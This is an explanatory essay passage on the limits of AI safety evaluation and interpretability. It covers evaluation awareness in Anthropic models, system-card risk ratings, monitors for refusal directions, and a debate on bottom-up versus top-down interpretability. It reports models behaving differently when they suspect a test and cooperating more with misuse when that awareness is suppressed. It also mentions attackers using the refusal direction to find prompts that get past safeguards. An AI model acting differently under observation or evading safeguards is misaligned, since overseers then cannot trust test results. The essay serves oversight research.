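For Mythos Preview, Anthropic found signs of evaluation awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns in simulated audits, and in most of these the model didn't mention it. It found such signs in only seven of about 2,700 turns from real use inside the company, or roughly 0.3%. The internal evidence therefore showed a difference between the tests and actual use that was mostly missing from the model's text. Anthropic says the rate could be higher in real situations with higher stakes.

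To estimate how much this difference matters, Anthropic suppressed the activity associated with evaluation awareness and repeated the audits. Misaligned behavior increased moderately, mainly because the model cooperated more with people trying to misuse it. Deception rose only slightly, and the overall rate of misaligned behavior stayed below the rate for Claude Opus 4.6 without suppression.

The researchers tried to suppress the model's suspicion to learn how it would behave in a condition that the ordinary tests didn't reproduce. This approach depends on the suppression removing the suspicion and little else. They kept the suppression weak because a stronger version made the outputs degenerate, so some suspicion may have remained. They also used an earlier version of the model, and the scenarios were still audits rather than real use.

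In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes figures from the November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. A review of the model's internal activity linked its awareness of being tested to a specific choice it made in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. These are shares of whole transcripts, so they can't be compared with the 7.6% for Mythos Preview, which uses a different scale. Cheema complains that the card hardly addresses whether this awareness makes the model's behavior better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell how far to adjust the test results.

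Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes claims about situations Anthropic has not tested. It argues that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and that the expected harm from unknown misalignment limited to certain contexts is low. For the first claim, it cites Anthropic's experience with earlier models and with deliberately adversarial training, the way the current models were trained, and an assessment of their alignment. This evidence supports a judgment of probability, not a proof about an input domain. The report acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes, and that misalignment in particular contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

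In the August report, Anthropic also raised its rating of the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to "low". The earlier rating was "very low", according to its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, 2026. Anthropic attributed the change to the recent disclosure of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, so the change was based on the models' behavior rather than a discovery about their internal mechanisms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, kept the rating at "low".

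Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on September 3, 2026, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings. According to a passage quoted in *GPT-6 Astra: The System Card, Alignment and What Comes Next*, OpenAI also used probes to identify refusals in its tests of dangerous capabilities. It counted these refusals as successes so that they wouldn't lead it to underestimate the model's capabilities. Using probes this way corrects a test score but doesn't predict the model's behavior in new situations.

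Google DeepMind researchers announced in March 2025 that they were giving lower priority to sparse autoencoders, which had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests (Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, AI Frontiers, 2025).

### Whether looking inside could block every jailbreak

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hopes developers will achieve much more with interpretability than they have so far. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he writes that developers can currently discover jailbreaks only by experiment, but that looking inside models might let them block all jailbreaks systematically. He compares the long-term goal to a brain scan that would be highly likely to reveal a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. He expects interpretability to reach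 this point within five to ten years, and Anthropic aims to be able to use it to reliably detect most problems by 2027.

Unlike a forecast, a monitor inside the model can examine each prompt as it arrives, so nobody has to think of the prompt in advance. Sharkey and colleagues also consider monitoring easier than prediction, and think that even a method based on correlations could be useful if it flags suspicious cases for further study. They describe earlier work that found a single direction in the activations of chat models that plays a causal role in refusing harmful requests. A developer could monitor that direction for signs that a prompt is suppressing it.

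To block every jailbreak, however, the developer would have to know that every jailbreak works by suppressing that direction or something else the monitor can detect. Tests on known jailbreaks can't establish this, for the same reason that tests of the model's answers can't establish how it will answer untested prompts. Attackers can also use knowledge of the refusal direction. According to Sharkey and colleagues, researchers have already used it to search for prompts that get past a model's safeguards.

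Amodei thought in 2025 that even a small model might have a billion or more concepts. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, Anthropic had found more than 30 million features, or about 3% of a billion.

A scan that finds nothing is reassuring only if it would probably have found a problem had there been one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden mechanism, and a scan would detect that mechanism 25% of the time and never raises a false alarm. A clean result lowers the 10% only to about 7.7%. If the scan would detect the mechanism 90% of the time, a clean result lowers it to about 1.1%. Lindsey and colleagues write that finding no problems using their method would justify only "a very modest update" in a safety case, because there is a significant chance that they missed the problem.

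Hendrycks and Hiscott think the whole approach is mistaken. They argue that AI models are complex systems like the weather or the brain, in which huge numbers of parts interact weakly. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following every molecule. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, and an explanation short enough for a person to understand has to leave out nearly all of that, including the edge cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer and where the risks often lie.

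They also cite two earlier studies whose findings did not fully carry over to other inputs. In the language model BERT, a neuron seemed to respond to one clear pattern, but the pattern disappeared when the researchers used a different dataset. Google DeepMind researchers spent months identifying the components of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, that were involved in a single task. Those components explained the behavior less well when the researchers changed the task's format slightly.

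The argument about edge cases is a strong objection to trusting a short explanation by itself. It is weaker against a sound proof, because lost detail only loosens the proof's bound. So far, this is little practical help for frontier models, since the bounds would be vacuous. Even the certificates researchers have obtained for GPT-2-sized models cover only tiny neighborhoods of single prompts.

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to work from the top down, starting with patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to properties such as honesty. They say this approach has already helped make models more honest and harder to attack, without an account of the underlying mechanism. But it has the same weakness on untested inputs as the features it would replace. Researchers have to find these patterns on some dataset, and the linear probes of Heindrich and colleagues, which also read activity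 across a whole layer, were unreliable on new datasets too.

Lindsey and colleagues defended the bottom-up approach two months before the essay appeared. Researchers can use a top-down method to test whether a model uses a particular concept, but they have to think of the concept first. Lindsey and colleagues expect that to get harder as models become more capable, and many of the mechanisms they found in Haiku surprised them. They regard the two approaches as complementary, because researchers can use a broad search to form hypotheses about what a model might be doing, then test them on many more prompts with simpler tools such as probes.
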